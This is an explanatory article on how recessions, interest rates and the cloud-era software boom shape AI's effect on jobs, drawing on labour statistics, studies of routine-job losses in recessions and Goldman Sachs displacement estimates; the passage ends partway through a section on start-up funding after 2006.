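# Career risk from AI in a recession and in a software boom, and why economic shocks make AI's effect on jobs hard to measure

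## What a recession, a software boom and AI each do to jobs

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that write text and computer code have spread through American offices since late 2022. Over the same few years, a pandemic hiring boom ended and US interest rates rose steeply. People who work in software, or are choosing a degree with an office job in mind, need to know whether the danger AI poses to a career depends on the state of the economy, and whether anyone can separate AI's effect on jobs from the economy's.

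Career risk is the chance of failing to enter a line of work, or of losing it, combined with the earnings lost as a result. It rises when employers turn down more applicants, when they lay off more workers, or when finding the next job takes longer. Any of these can happen without the others. If a firm stops hiring but lays nobody off, its staff keep their jobs but applicants can't get jobs there. A layoff costs a worker little if they find another job within a month, but a great deal if the search takes a year and the new job pays less.

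The unemployment rate measures only part of this. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release, counts people as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week. A computer science graduate who works a few shifts in a café is therefore employed, even though she has not found the work she trained for. The unemployment count also leaves out most jobless people who have not looked for work in the past four weeks. In October 2026, about 6 million Americans wanted a job but were outside the labour force, which includes only people who are employed or officially unemployed.

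### Hiring flows and employment stocks

The employment stock is the number of people in work on a given date. The hiring flow is the number of people employers take on over a period, usually a month. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

stock at the end = stock at the start + hires − quits − layoffs − other departures

A firm with 1,000 staff might lose 2 per cent of them to resignations each month and hire 20 people to replace them. If it then halves hiring to 10 a month without laying anyone off, its headcount falls by only 1 per cent in the first month and about 11 per cent over a year, even though applicants have half as many openings from the start.

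A fall in hiring affects new entrants first, because people who already have jobs can stay in them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, of the roughly 7 million Americans unemployed in October 2026, 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Another 3.1 million had entered or re-entered the labour force, 778,000 of them for the first time. A low layoff rate does not help this second group find work. Weak hiring is also partly self-reinforcing, because employees who see few openings stop quitting, which leaves their employers with fewer posts to refill.

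### Three kinds of economic shock

"The economy" covers several different things that can happen to an employer, and they do not all threaten the same people.

In a recession like the one in 2008, demand and bank lending collapse together, and interest rates then fall very low. Firms that cannot cover their wage bill lay people off, and firms that can still cover it become cautious and stop hiring. All three parts of career risk get worse at once, because the people laid off compete with new graduates for the few remaining vacancies.

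A rise in interest rates without a recession, as in 2022, is a narrower shock that mainly hurts industries that spend now for income later, such as software. Customers keep buying, but income expected years from now is worth less today. Suppose a software firm expects a new product to bring in $1 million in five years. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, that is worth about $950,000 today; at 5 per cent, it is worth about $780,000. Some products that were barely worth building no longer are, so the firm cancels the hiring it had planned for them. Its existing products still need their staff, so hiring tends to fall before layoffs rise.

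During the cloud-era boom, from about 2010 to early 2022, software firms and software jobs grew, helped by cheap capital and by cloud computing, which let new firms rent computers over the internet instead of buying them. Unlike in a recession, employers competed for staff, so it was easier to enter the field, and a developer who lost a job could expect to find another soon. Anyone who measures AI's effect against the 2021 job market is using a baseline near the top of that boom.

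The dates matter for everything that follows:

- September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers fails, partway through a US recession that lasts from December 2007 to June 2009. By December the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has cut its interest rate almost to zero.
- About 2010 to early 2022: Software employment climbs through a long expansion, which the pandemic interrupts sharply in the spring of 2020.
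- March 2022: The Federal Reserve starts raising rates against inflation. US job openings peak in the same month, at a rate of 7.5 per cent, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Two Federal Reserve economists, Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, call this the most natural date from which to look for an effect on jobs, though they note that some AI coding tools came earlier.
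- July 2023: The Federal Reserve makes the last of that run of increases. It later brings rates part of the way down.
- 2025: Hiring stalls. Employers add 9,700 jobs a month on average, which ABC News, in *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), put down to high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy.
- September 2026: The Federal Reserve raises its rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, the first increase since July 2023, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026).

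### Confounders

The first interest rate rise of 2022 came only eight months before ChatGPT's release, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring AI's effect on jobs. Interest rates are a confounder, meaning that they affect the outcome (jobs) and are also linked to the suspected cause (AI), so people can mistake their effect for AI's.

If a café switches to a cheaper brand of coffee in the same month that the council digs up the street outside, and takings drop by a third, the owner can't tell from the takings alone whether the coffee was to blame. Comparing them with the takings of a second café on the same street that kept its old coffee would help a good deal. The cause is harder to identify if the owner bought the cheaper coffee because the roadworks had already cut into his income. Researchers face the same difficulty when employers turn to AI because money is tight.

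*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), identifies two possible disruptions to the labour market around 2022 besides interest rates. Firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work had made juniors harder to train and so less attractive to hire. These other possible causes are why the best-known study of young workers in AI-exposed jobs has drawn so much argument.

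### How researchers score exposure to AI

For their equivalent of the second café, researchers use occupations that AI could barely affect and compare them with occupations it could affect a lot. They sort occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. They usually base the score on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations.

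Two well-known methods turn a list of tasks into a score. In the 2024 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rate O*NET's work activities, and found that its ratings largely agreed with people's. In 2025, Handa and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used data on what people do with AI, having the company's model, Claude, match each user query to the O*NET task it most resembled. More than a third of the queries matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ only 3.4 per cent of the workforce.

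Crane and Soto compared the two scores by selecting the most exposed occupations on each, enough to cover about a fifth of US private employment. Occupations with 10.0 per cent of employment were in the top group on both scores, those with another 9.9 per cent only on the GPT-4 ratings, and those with 8.8 per cent only on the Claude data. About half of the employment in each top group is therefore missing from the other, so a researcher who swaps one score for the other studies a rather different set of workers.

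Both scores have weaknesses. GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the model had little to rely on beyond the description of AI in its instructions. The Claude data came from one company's chatbot and left out business customers. Crane and Soto suggest that the ratings may be better at identifying occupations that AI will reach eventually, and the usage data better at identifying those it has already reached. That would explain some of the gap between the scores, but it would still be unclear which one to use in a study of jobs lost by 2026.

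Both scores place more than 98 per cent of employment in coding occupations in the top group, so a finding about programmers does not depend on the choice of score in the way that a finding about "exposed jobs" does. But cheap capital also did much to increase hiring in software, which makes interest rates an especially plausible rival explanation for changes in programmers' employment.

A high score also doesn't mean that jobs will be lost. If AI helps programmers finish sooner, employers may want fewer of them, or more if cheaper software attracts more buyers.

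### The US labour market in late 2026

American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell anyway, to 4.0 per cent. It had been 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), which also quotes an economist at the ratings agency Fitch calling the November jobs report "a shocker". *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes another economist calling the same report "awesomely strong".

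The two headline figures come from different surveys, one of employers and one of households. In the household survey, the number of people in work rose by 22,000 and the labour force shrank by 178,000, so the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000. Most of that fall came from the smaller labour force rather than extra jobs.

This reflects a fall in the breakeven rate, the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep unemployment steady. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reports an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the rate peaked at about 250,000 in 2023 and had dropped to roughly 10,000 by July 2025, largely because fewer immigrants were arriving. Other forecasters put it at 20,000 or 50,000. By any of these estimates, some job growth that would have meant rising unemployment in 2023 no longer does, so low job growth is now weaker evidence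 that employers don't want staff.

It is also easy to read too much into one month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in the employer survey as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs. The loss of 6,000 is smaller than that, and so is the gap between it and the gain forecasters expected. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats the loss as ordinary noise. He prefers the three-month average, a gain of 47,000 a month, and thinks the job market is slowly improving.

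Layoffs are rare. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026). The Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number a little, but the American workforce has also roughly doubled since 1969, so the same number of claims is now a smaller share of workers. In October employers laid off about 1 per cent of their staff and hired at a rate of only 3.4 per cent. The job openings rate was 4.6 per cent, far below its 2022 peak. Economists call this a low-hire, low-fire market.

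People who believe AI is already taking jobs can cite the hiring figures. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. In November, 28 per cent of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. Announced job cuts rose 71 per cent from October to November, and Marketplace reports that Procter & Gamble and Allstate alluded to AI in theirs. Those who think AI has had little effect can cite the layoff figures and Irwin's observation that October's new openings were largely in finance and professional services, which AI is supposed to affect most. They can also cite SIEPR's finding that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

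Several of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Berger points out that the long-term share of unemployment has risen because short-term unemployment has fallen, while the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or longer has hardly changed. Announced job cuts are still well below their 2025 level. On the other side, job openings don't always lead to hires, and the hiring rate did not change in October. Comparing unemployment across occupations also misses graduates who have never had a job, the group most likely to feel an early effect, because they have no previous occupation.

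Even when the figures are sound, their cause is unclear. Hiring would be slow if AI had taken over the work that juniors used to do, but also if borrowing were expensive. CBS News, in *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), blamed interest rates and inflation for November's numbers without citing AI. Low layoffs might mean that AI threatens few jobs, or that employers with healthy sales have had no reason yet to find out which jobs they could do without. Economists at Goldman Sachs lean towards the second explanation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports their estimate that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and more when it slows, as it did with clerks and machine operators in earlier recessions. They expect the low-hire, low-fire market to last about another year. If they are right about automation,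 the low layoffs of 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen in a recession.

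## Why automatable jobs tend to disappear in recessions

Most of the cuts American employers have made to routine jobs since 1990 came in and around recessions. These jobs consist mainly of tasks that follow set procedures. The reason for the timing isn't obvious, because software that could take over clerical work would save an employer money in good years too. Economists have proposed several explanations. Some imply that a recession speeds up automation, and others imply only that the job losses come in recessions. Predicting what AI will do to jobs in the next downturn requires knowing which is right.

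### Why firms put off reorganising until business is slow

When an office changes how it works, staff have to learn the new system, and for a while they make mistakes and customers wait longer. This disruption loses the firm sales in a busy year, but in a slack year its staff have time to spare.

Suppose that automating a task would save a firm $10,000 a year, but the disruption would cost it $30,000 in a busy year and $10,000 in a slump. The savings would cover that cost in three years if the firm automated in a busy year, and in one year if it automated in a slump. A firm that wants its money back within two years would therefore automate only in a slump.

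Even a more patient firm may do better to wait for a slump. Each year of delay costs it $10,000 in savings, but a slump would cut the cost of the disruption by $20,000, so waiting saves money if the slump comes within two years. The software would also have less work to do in a slump. If that reduced the savings to $8,000 a year, the firm would recover its costs in 15 months, still much sooner than three years.

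*Short-run pain, long-run gain?* applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, firms adopt new technology mostly in downturns, and workers learn new skills then too, because both lose less by stopping their usual work. This makes recessions deeper, but the technology spreads sooner.

A recession also threatens jobs that are barely profitable. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year and does work worth $52,000. If falling prices reduce the value of that work by 10 per cent, to $46,800, the firm loses money on the job and may cut it. When prices recover, the firm could restore the job, but it would have to recruit and train someone, and by then software may do most of the work for less.

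The firm could have bought the software earlier, but managers often have reasons to keep people on that have little to do with output. Lichtenberg quotes a list of eight such reasons by the political writer Richard Hanania, including wanting someone to share the blame when things go wrong. It is harder for a manager to keep people on for these reasons when the budget is shrinking.

Automation can also spread without any firm changing its methods. If one insurer processes claims with twenty clerks and its rival uses five clerks and a computer system, both may survive while business is good. In a slump the first insurer closes and its customers move to the second. Economists call this cleansing and trace the idea to Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1930s.

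The last explanation is that a recession lets employers raise their requirements even without new technology. When hundreds of people apply for each job, an employer can require a degree or three years' experience and still fill it at the old wage. Applicants without a degree suffer just as much as if software had changed the job, but their difficulty should ease once applicants become scarce again, unless the job itself has changed.

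### When routine jobs disappeared

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, revised 2018), Jaimovich and Siu tracked routine jobs through US recessions, using monthly household survey data from July 1967 to December 2017. They classified secretaries, bank tellers, shop assistants and machine operators as routine workers. Their non-routine group included managers, doctors and computer programmers, as well as lower-paid service workers such as janitors and bartenders, whose work is hard to reduce to a fixed procedure. They measured employment relative to the adult population so that population growth would not hide a decline.

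Routine employment held roughly steady on this measure until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. It fell in steps, dropping 3.5 per cent going into the trough of the 1991 recession, 6.2 per cent in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession, and 11.8 per cent during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Between recessions it was nearly flat. Recessions and the six months on either side of them accounted for 88 per cent of the decline but only about a fifth of the months from 1990 to 2017. Some accounts give 92 per cent, the figure from the paper's first version, as summarised in NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2013).

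Employment also became slower to recover. After the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, it stopped falling within six months. After the next three recessions, it kept falling for 17, 23 and 23 months, even though output took only slightly longer than before to regain half of its losses, an average of nine months instead of seven. When output recovers much faster than employment after a recession, economists call it a jobless recovery.

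To find out how far routine jobs were responsible, Jaimovich and Siu estimated what total employment would have been if those jobs had recovered as they did after the three early recessions. For each later recession, they replaced actual routine employment with the average path from the early recoveries, scaled to match the size of the later fall, and added the actual figures for non-routine jobs. The table shows the results, with months counted from the end of each recession.

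| Recession ending in | Months until employment stopped falling: actual | If routine jobs had recovered as before | Months until employment regained its level at the recession's end: actual | If routine jobs had recovered as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 | 5 | 31 | 10 or fewer |
| 2001 | 23 | 5 | 55 | 10 or fewer |
| 2009 | 23 | 7 | 76 | 18 |

When Jaimovich and Siu did the reverse, giving non-routine jobs their old pattern of recovery and leaving routine jobs as they were, total employment still showed no clear recovery. They make clear that this is an accounting exercise. It assumes that non-routine jobs would have followed the same path if employers had rehired their clerks and machine operators, and it does not show that technology is why employers didn't.

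The steps in routine employment don't establish the cause either, because automation at a steady pace can produce them. Suppose that automation removes 1 per cent of routine jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1 per cent a year during eight years of growth and then removes 8 per cent in a one-year recession. Routine employment will stay flat for eight years and fall by 9 per cent in the recession, even though the pace of automation never changed.

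The two accounts have different implications for AI. If recessions speed up automation, a deep one would bring forward job losses that might otherwise have come years later, or not at all. If automation proceeds at its own pace, growth hides the losses until a recession comes.

### Routine jobs and volatile industries

Many routine workers are in industries that shrink in every recession, whatever the state of technology. Foote and Ryan (2014), in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, compiled quarterly figures on employment by occupation from 1947 to 2013. Employment in routine manual jobs, such as assembly work, rose and fell sharply with the economy throughout that period. They think this is mainly because most of these workers are in manufacturing and construction, where sales swing widely. The swings in employment did not get bigger over the decades. One might have expected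 them to if computers had given factories a new reason to cut staff in a slump.

Jaimovich and Siu answer this objection fairly well for the long decline and the slow recoveries. Manufacturing accounts for only 37 per cent of the routine jobs lost since 1990, and construction for 6 per cent. Outside manufacturing, routine employment still fell by about a fifth relative to population. They also estimated what would have happened if manufacturing alone had recovered as it used to. Total employment would still have been lower two years after the 2001 and 2009 recessions than when each one ended.

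They also checked whether low education explained the loss of routine jobs, and found that the kind of work mattered a great deal even among people with the same schooling. Among people whose education stopped at high school, 91 per cent of the jobs lost since 1990 were routine. In the Great Recession, this group's routine employment fell by 13.2 per cent and its non-routine employment by only 0.5 per cent.

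None of this addresses Foote and Ryan's point about the depth of job losses during the recession itself, which must depend partly on which industries lose customers. Their results for office work are more relevant to AI. Employment in sales, clerical and high-skill jobs has become more sensitive to recessions over time. Foote and Ryan also found that unemployed middle-skill workers without a degree rarely move into high-skill or low-skill work. If these workers can't return to the kind of job they had, they are likely to stop looking for work.

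### What employers asked for after the Great Recession

Comparing cities is a better way to find out whether a recession speeds up automation. Employers across the country can buy the same software. If employers in the cities that the recession hit hardest made the biggest changes to the jobs they offer, the recession is more likely to be the cause than the technology alone.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used about 100 million online job advertisements from 2007, before the worst of the recession, and from 2010 to 2015 to measure how often employers asked for education, experience, cognitive skills such as problem-solving, and computer skills. According to Dutta (2018), in *Did the Great Recession Increase Skill Requirements?*, all four requirements became more common, and they rose more in metropolitan areas where the recession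 had done more damage. Employers in those areas were asking for more from applicants for the same occupation, so the larger rise was not due to a change in which occupations were advertised. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* describes the increase as sizeable and attributes it largely to individual firms raising their requirements for jobs they had advertised before.

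Employers' requirements were still higher at the end of 2015, after other measures of the local job market had recovered, and the increase was mostly at firms that had raised them early on. This suggests that employers weren't simply taking advantage of having many applicants. If they had been, they should have dropped the extra requirements as the number of applicants fell.

As employers raised their skill requirements, they also invested more in technology and equipment, which they would not have needed to do if they were only being choosy. Firms in harder-hit areas increased their spending on information technology more than firms elsewhere, and firms with more information technology asked for more skills. Among publicly traded companies, those that raised their requirements the most also added the most equipment and other capital.

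Dutta reports that Hershbein and Kahn tentatively favour cleansing as the explanation, meaning that old-fashioned firms closed and modern ones took their place. That is hard to reconcile with the Upjohn Institute's account, in which individual firms raised their own requirements. Under cleansing, requirements would have risen mainly because the mix of firms changed. The rise probably owes more to firms reorganising while business was slow, though some closures may well have contributed.

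The requirements rose most for routine office jobs, such as reception work, rather than for routine manual ones. Wages for these office jobs also rose relative to others, as did their share of employment, whereas routine manual jobs declined in relative terms. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine office jobs were disappearing too, but they studied the whole country, while Hershbein and Kahn compared badly hit cities with less badly hit ones. The two findings are compatible because an occupation can shrink nationally while holding up relatively well in the cities that reorganised most.

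The recession could therefore do lasting harm to a school-leaver hoping to become a receptionist, even where the job survived, because employers now wanted someone with a degree. Hershbein and Kahn point out that sudden change is also harder to adjust to. Many people find their skills out of date at the same time and have to compete for the same training places and vacancies.

Their evidence comes closer than any other to showing that a recession speeds up automation, but it includes no advertisements from 2008 or 2009, so it cannot show how requirements changed during the recession itself. Advertisements also record only what employers asked for, and firms sometimes hire people who don't meet every requirement. Credit also complicates the comparison between cities.

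### Why scarce credit might slow automation down

A recession like that of 2008 leaves firms idle but also makes it hard to borrow. If the firm in the earlier example also needed $40,000 of equipment, automating in a slack year would cost $50,000 in total and take five years to pay back. The bank might refuse the loan, leaving the firm without the money to automate even though it has plenty of time to reorganise.

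*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez, 2019) estimates a model of the US economy in which firms must spend money to adopt new technology. It attributes a significant part of the weak productivity growth after the Great Recession to firms cutting that spending. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine Biased Technological Change In Western Europe* (Rabensteiner, 2025) presents two rival hypotheses, that recessions speed up technological change and that they slow it down.

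These findings conflict less than they seem to. A national credit squeeze affects every city, so comparisons between cities miss most of its effect. Firms in Hershbein and Kahn's hard-hit cities could have invested more than firms elsewhere, even if firms everywhere invested less than they would have without the recession. Firms may also cut some kinds of investment and keep others. A firm in trouble may stop developing a new product that would have raised productivity and perhaps created jobs, but still pay to automate its filing clerks' work.

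This restraint may apply less to AI, because firms usually pay for it by subscription or by usage. A firm that cancels a vacancy and gives its remaining staff an AI tool doesn't need a loan, since it can pay the monthly bill out of the salary it has saved. This is attractive when cash is short, so the credit squeeze could even encourage it.

However, the subscription is often the smaller part of the cost. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, said in Goldman Sachs' podcast *How will AI impact the labor market* that an AI system can do a task only if it has the right information. In a doctor's surgery, that soon includes private medical records, which someone has to connect to the system safely. If the work allows few mistakes, running a good enough system may also cost more than it saves. Thompson expects large businesses to automate well before small ones.

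Firms have to pay for most of that work before they save anything, just as they do with machinery. Coding is a partial exception. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, speaking on the same podcast, said that most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use AI applications, but software engineers can manage without them because they know how to instruct the models and check the results. A credit squeeze would therefore slow AI adoption least in software teams, as long as AI companies could still raise enough money to keep prices low. It would do more to protect jobs at a small insurer whose records are spread over three old databases.

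### Recoveries outside the United States

Computers spread through offices in every rich country, so if they caused jobless recoveries in the United States, other rich countries should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2016), using yearly figures for 28 industries to study 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011.

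Across these countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries that relied heavily on routine work lost more jobs than others in recessions, but this was also true before 1985, and the gap did not widen. Graetz and Michaels got the same results when they ranked industries by how much of their work robots could do. Their results for the United States alone broadly agreed with Jaimovich and Siu's.

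They conclude that technology did not cause jobless recoveries outside the United States, and that something particular to America may explain those that happened there. Other economists have suggested that longer unemployment benefits made people slower to take jobs, or that weaker unions made it easier for firms to replace staff.

Jaimovich and Siu respond that figures for whole industries are poorly suited to studying occupations. A bank employs both tellers and economists, so its total headcount can hide changes in either job. They ran their own test on 14 Western European countries. Before 1990, employment in the year after a recession grew, on average, by 1.44 times the amount lost during the recession. After 1990, it kept falling, by a further 0.73 times the original loss, although output recovered about as strongly as before.

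The two pairs of researchers disagree about whether recoveries outside the United States became jobless, possibly in part because Jaimovich and Siu measure each recovery against the size of the preceding loss and Graetz and Michaels don't. The European test also covers all jobs together, so even if it is right, it can't show that routine jobs were responsible for jobless recoveries. Jaimovich and Siu accept that the question needs better data on occupations in other countries. Until those data exist, the American record is an uncertain guide to what a recession would do to office workers in Stockholm or London.

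### Office and software jobs from 2008 to 2010

The Great Recession affected office workers very differently depending on their jobs. Routine employment, which includes secretaries, data-entry staff and bank tellers as well as factory workers, fell by 11.8 per cent relative to population during the recession and by another 2.3 per cent in the two years after it. It had not recovered by the end of 2017. Routine office jobs and routine manual jobs both followed this pattern.

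Programmers belong to Jaimovich and Siu's non-routine group, which fared much better than the routine group. Its employment fell by 1.1 per cent in the last ten months of the recession and by 1.8 per cent in the sixteen months after that. Non-routine jobs made up about half of employment but only about 6 per cent of the jobs lost in the recession. The group is very broad, ranging from doctors to bartenders, so some programmers will have done much worse than the average.

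Automation at the time also tended to create work for programmers. Dutta gives the example of a cash machine that can process cheques, which does the job of a bank clerk but needs a programmer. When firms in hard-hit cities spent more on information technology, some of that money presumably paid for software and the people who wrote it. The 2001 recession had been harder on programmers because it followed a bust in the technology industry.

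Programmers can't count on the same protection from AI, because coding is among the tasks it does best. Foote and Ryan found that high-skill jobs have become more sensitive to recessions, which is another reason not to expect a repeat of 2008.

### Goldman Sachs on the next downturn

In October 2025, the Goldman Sachs economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei warned that the full effect of AI on jobs might not appear until the next recession. They argued that firms use recessions to lay off workers in their less productive departments, especially after a productivity boom, when they may have hired too many people (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*).

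A year later, their colleague Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9 per cent of American workers could lose their current jobs to AI, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). On the podcast, Briggs described the 9 per cent as about 15 million people over ten years, most of whom would eventually find other work.

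The arithmetic behind the estimate is simple. Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity, the output from each hour of work, by 15 per cent. Zhao (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the historical relationships he then applies. Each 1 per cent rise in productivity due to technology has pushed up to about 0.6 per cent of workers out of their jobs and reduced hiring by about 0.2 per cent:

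15 × 0.6 = 9 per cent displaced

15 × 0.2 = 3 per cent from slower hiring

Both results therefore depend on the 15 per cent, which is a forecast, and on AI displacing as many workers for each gain in productivity as earlier technologies did. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague used the same 15 per cent to estimate that 6 to 7 per cent of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent. The 9 per cent is well inside that range, so the increase doesn't mean much. Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent over the next five years. His figure allows for new jobs and covers a shorter period, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.

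If 15 million people lost their jobs at an even rate over ten years, that would be 125,000 a month. American employers already lay off about 1.6 million people a month, so layoffs would rise by about 8 per cent, and few people outside the affected occupations might notice. If a third of the 15 million lost their jobs during an 18-month recession, the number would rise to nearly 280,000 a month, in addition to the layoffs that any recession brings, and those people would be looking for work when fewer employers were hiring. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), which still used the 6 to 7 per cent estimate, put the rise in unemployment at 0.6 percentage points if the change took a decade, and said it would be much larger if it came early. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that the bank also sees signs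 that AI layoffs do lasting damage.

Briggs's evidence that job losses would bunch together comes partly from the same steps in routine employment that Jaimovich and Siu described. It has the same weakness, because steady automation could also produce those steps. Briggs also compared industries and found that a 1 per cent gain in productivity from technology normally raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points more when unemployment was already rising across the economy. The effect was therefore between a quarter and two-thirds larger in a downturn.

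He also looked at 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, including typists, proofreaders, travel agents and photo processors. On average they lost about 25 per cent of their jobs in five years, plus another 4 per cent for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. Unemployment rose by about five points in the Great Recession, which would imply a further loss of 20 per cent. Perhaps a quarter of that extra loss has nothing to do with technology, because a one-point rise in unemployment means that roughly 1 per cent of all workers have lost their jobs. The 25 occupations are also the ones that technology damaged most, so their losses are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for everyone whose work AI can do.

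These occupations shrank more because people left or lost their jobs than because employers hired less. Zhao reports that the share of workers leaving or losing their jobs each year rose in 19 of the 25 after the technology arrived, by 3.8 percentage points on average. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by 0.7 points. In the United States in 2026, by contrast, hiring is weak and layoffs are rare. Either most of the weakness in hiring has causes other than AI, or AI is affecting jobs differently from earlier office technology. If the second is true, historical averages are a poor basis for forecasting AI's effect on jobs in a recession.

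The older evidence applies best to jobs that are both routine and exposed to AI. Acemoglu thinks customer service and back-office work are the most vulnerable now, and estimates that they employ 8 or 9 million Americans. Employers cut jobs like these in each of the post-1990 recessions that Jaimovich and Siu studied, and they now have a better substitute for the workers. No such record exists for programmers, analysts and other non-routine workers, because until recently no technology could do much of their work. In theory, the reasons for reorganising in a slump should apply to them too. Even for routine jobs, the American evidence comes from only a handful of recessions.

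Waiting for a slump also makes sense only if automation saves little compared with the disruption it causes. In the example at the start of this section, the software saved $10,000 a year and a slump made the changeover $20,000 cheaper, so the firm could afford to wait two years. If an AI system saved $40,000 a year, a year's delay would cost twice the $20,000 gained by waiting, so the firm would automate at once, even when busy. On this reasoning, the more useful AI becomes, the less its effect on jobs will depend on recessions. Goldman Sachs does not forecast a recession for 2027, so a jump in AI layoffs that year would suggest that the savings had become too large for firms to put off automating.

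## How the cloud-era boom created software jobs, and whether AI could do the same

A long software boom could offset much of AI's damage to programmers' careers, and AI might help start one by making software cheaper. The cloud-era boom is a precedent. Starting a software firm became much cheaper after 2006, and employment in the two main software industries nearly doubled over the next sixteen years. Cheap computing and low interest rates both contributed, and AI is only partly like them.

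### Why renting computers led to more start-ups

Until 2006, anyone launching an online service had to buy servers, networking equipment and databases before knowing whether customers would come. That year Amazon began renting out storage and computing power through Amazon Web Services. A start-up could then rent a little capacity and add more as customers arrived.

Renting computers costs more per machine than buying them, as Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018). Renting still makes financial sense for start-ups because many fail, and those that rent can fail before spending much. Dropbox, a file-storage firm founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015, by which time it was large enough to save money by running its own.

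Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young firms, usually pay in stages so that they can stop after a bad start. Let X be the cost of the first stage, Y the cost of the second, V the value of the firm if it succeeds, and p its chance of success once it has come through the first stage. Investors break even only if the chance of coming through the first stage is at least

X / (p × V − Y)

Ewens and colleagues give an example in which the first stage costs $4 million, the second costs $10 million, success is worth $100 million, and a firm that gets through the first stage has a 40 per cent chance of success (p). Such a firm is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = $30 million to investors before they pay for the second stage. Investors should therefore fund the first stage only if the firm has at least a 4/30, or 13 per cent, chance of getting through it. If renting computers cuts the cost of the first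 stage to $2 million, that minimum falls to 7 per cent, and start-ups with a chance between 7 and 13 per cent become worth trying.

Interest rates also affect this calculation, because the $100 million is years away. The table shows the lowest chance of first-stage success that investors would accept if the money arrived five years after the second stage.

| Interest rate | First stage costs $4 million | First stage costs $2 million |
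|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 14 per cent | 7 per cent |

In this example, halving the cost of the first stage matters more than cutting interest rates by four points, but doing both gets far more start-ups funded than either does alone. Low rates also increased the money available to venture funds, because pension funds and university endowments had more reason to invest in them when safe bonds paid almost nothing.

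Each extra start-up needed developers to build its product, and the few that succeeded needed many more. Established firms then had to improve their own software to keep up, so they competed for the same developers.

### Start-up funding and jobs after 2006

Ewens and colleagues tested the first step in this chain by examining the first funding rounds of 8,961 American start-ups between 2002 and 2010. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how outcomes changed for start-ups in sectors that cloud computing helped, such as software and online retail, with how they changed in sectors such as drugs and semiconductors, where rented servers made little difference to the cost of starting up.

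First funding rounds in the cloud sectors became 15 to 27 per cent smaller relative to those in other sectors. The number of firms receiving a first investment rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in the cloud sectors, and from 350 to 450 in the comparison sectors. If the cloud sectors had grown only as fast as the others, they would have had about 480 newly funded firms a year, so cloud computing may account for more than 200 of the 700.

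Investors also took fewer board seats, abandoned more start-ups after the first funding round, and backed younger, less experienced founders. Jobs at these start-ups were therefore riskier for developers than start-up jobs had been before, although a boom makes it easier to find another job.

Low interest rates could distort this comparison only if they helped the cloud sectors more than the others. There is no strong reason to think they did, since drug developers usually wait longer for income than software firms. But the data stop in 2010, so they cover only the first two years of near-zero rates and miss most of the boom.

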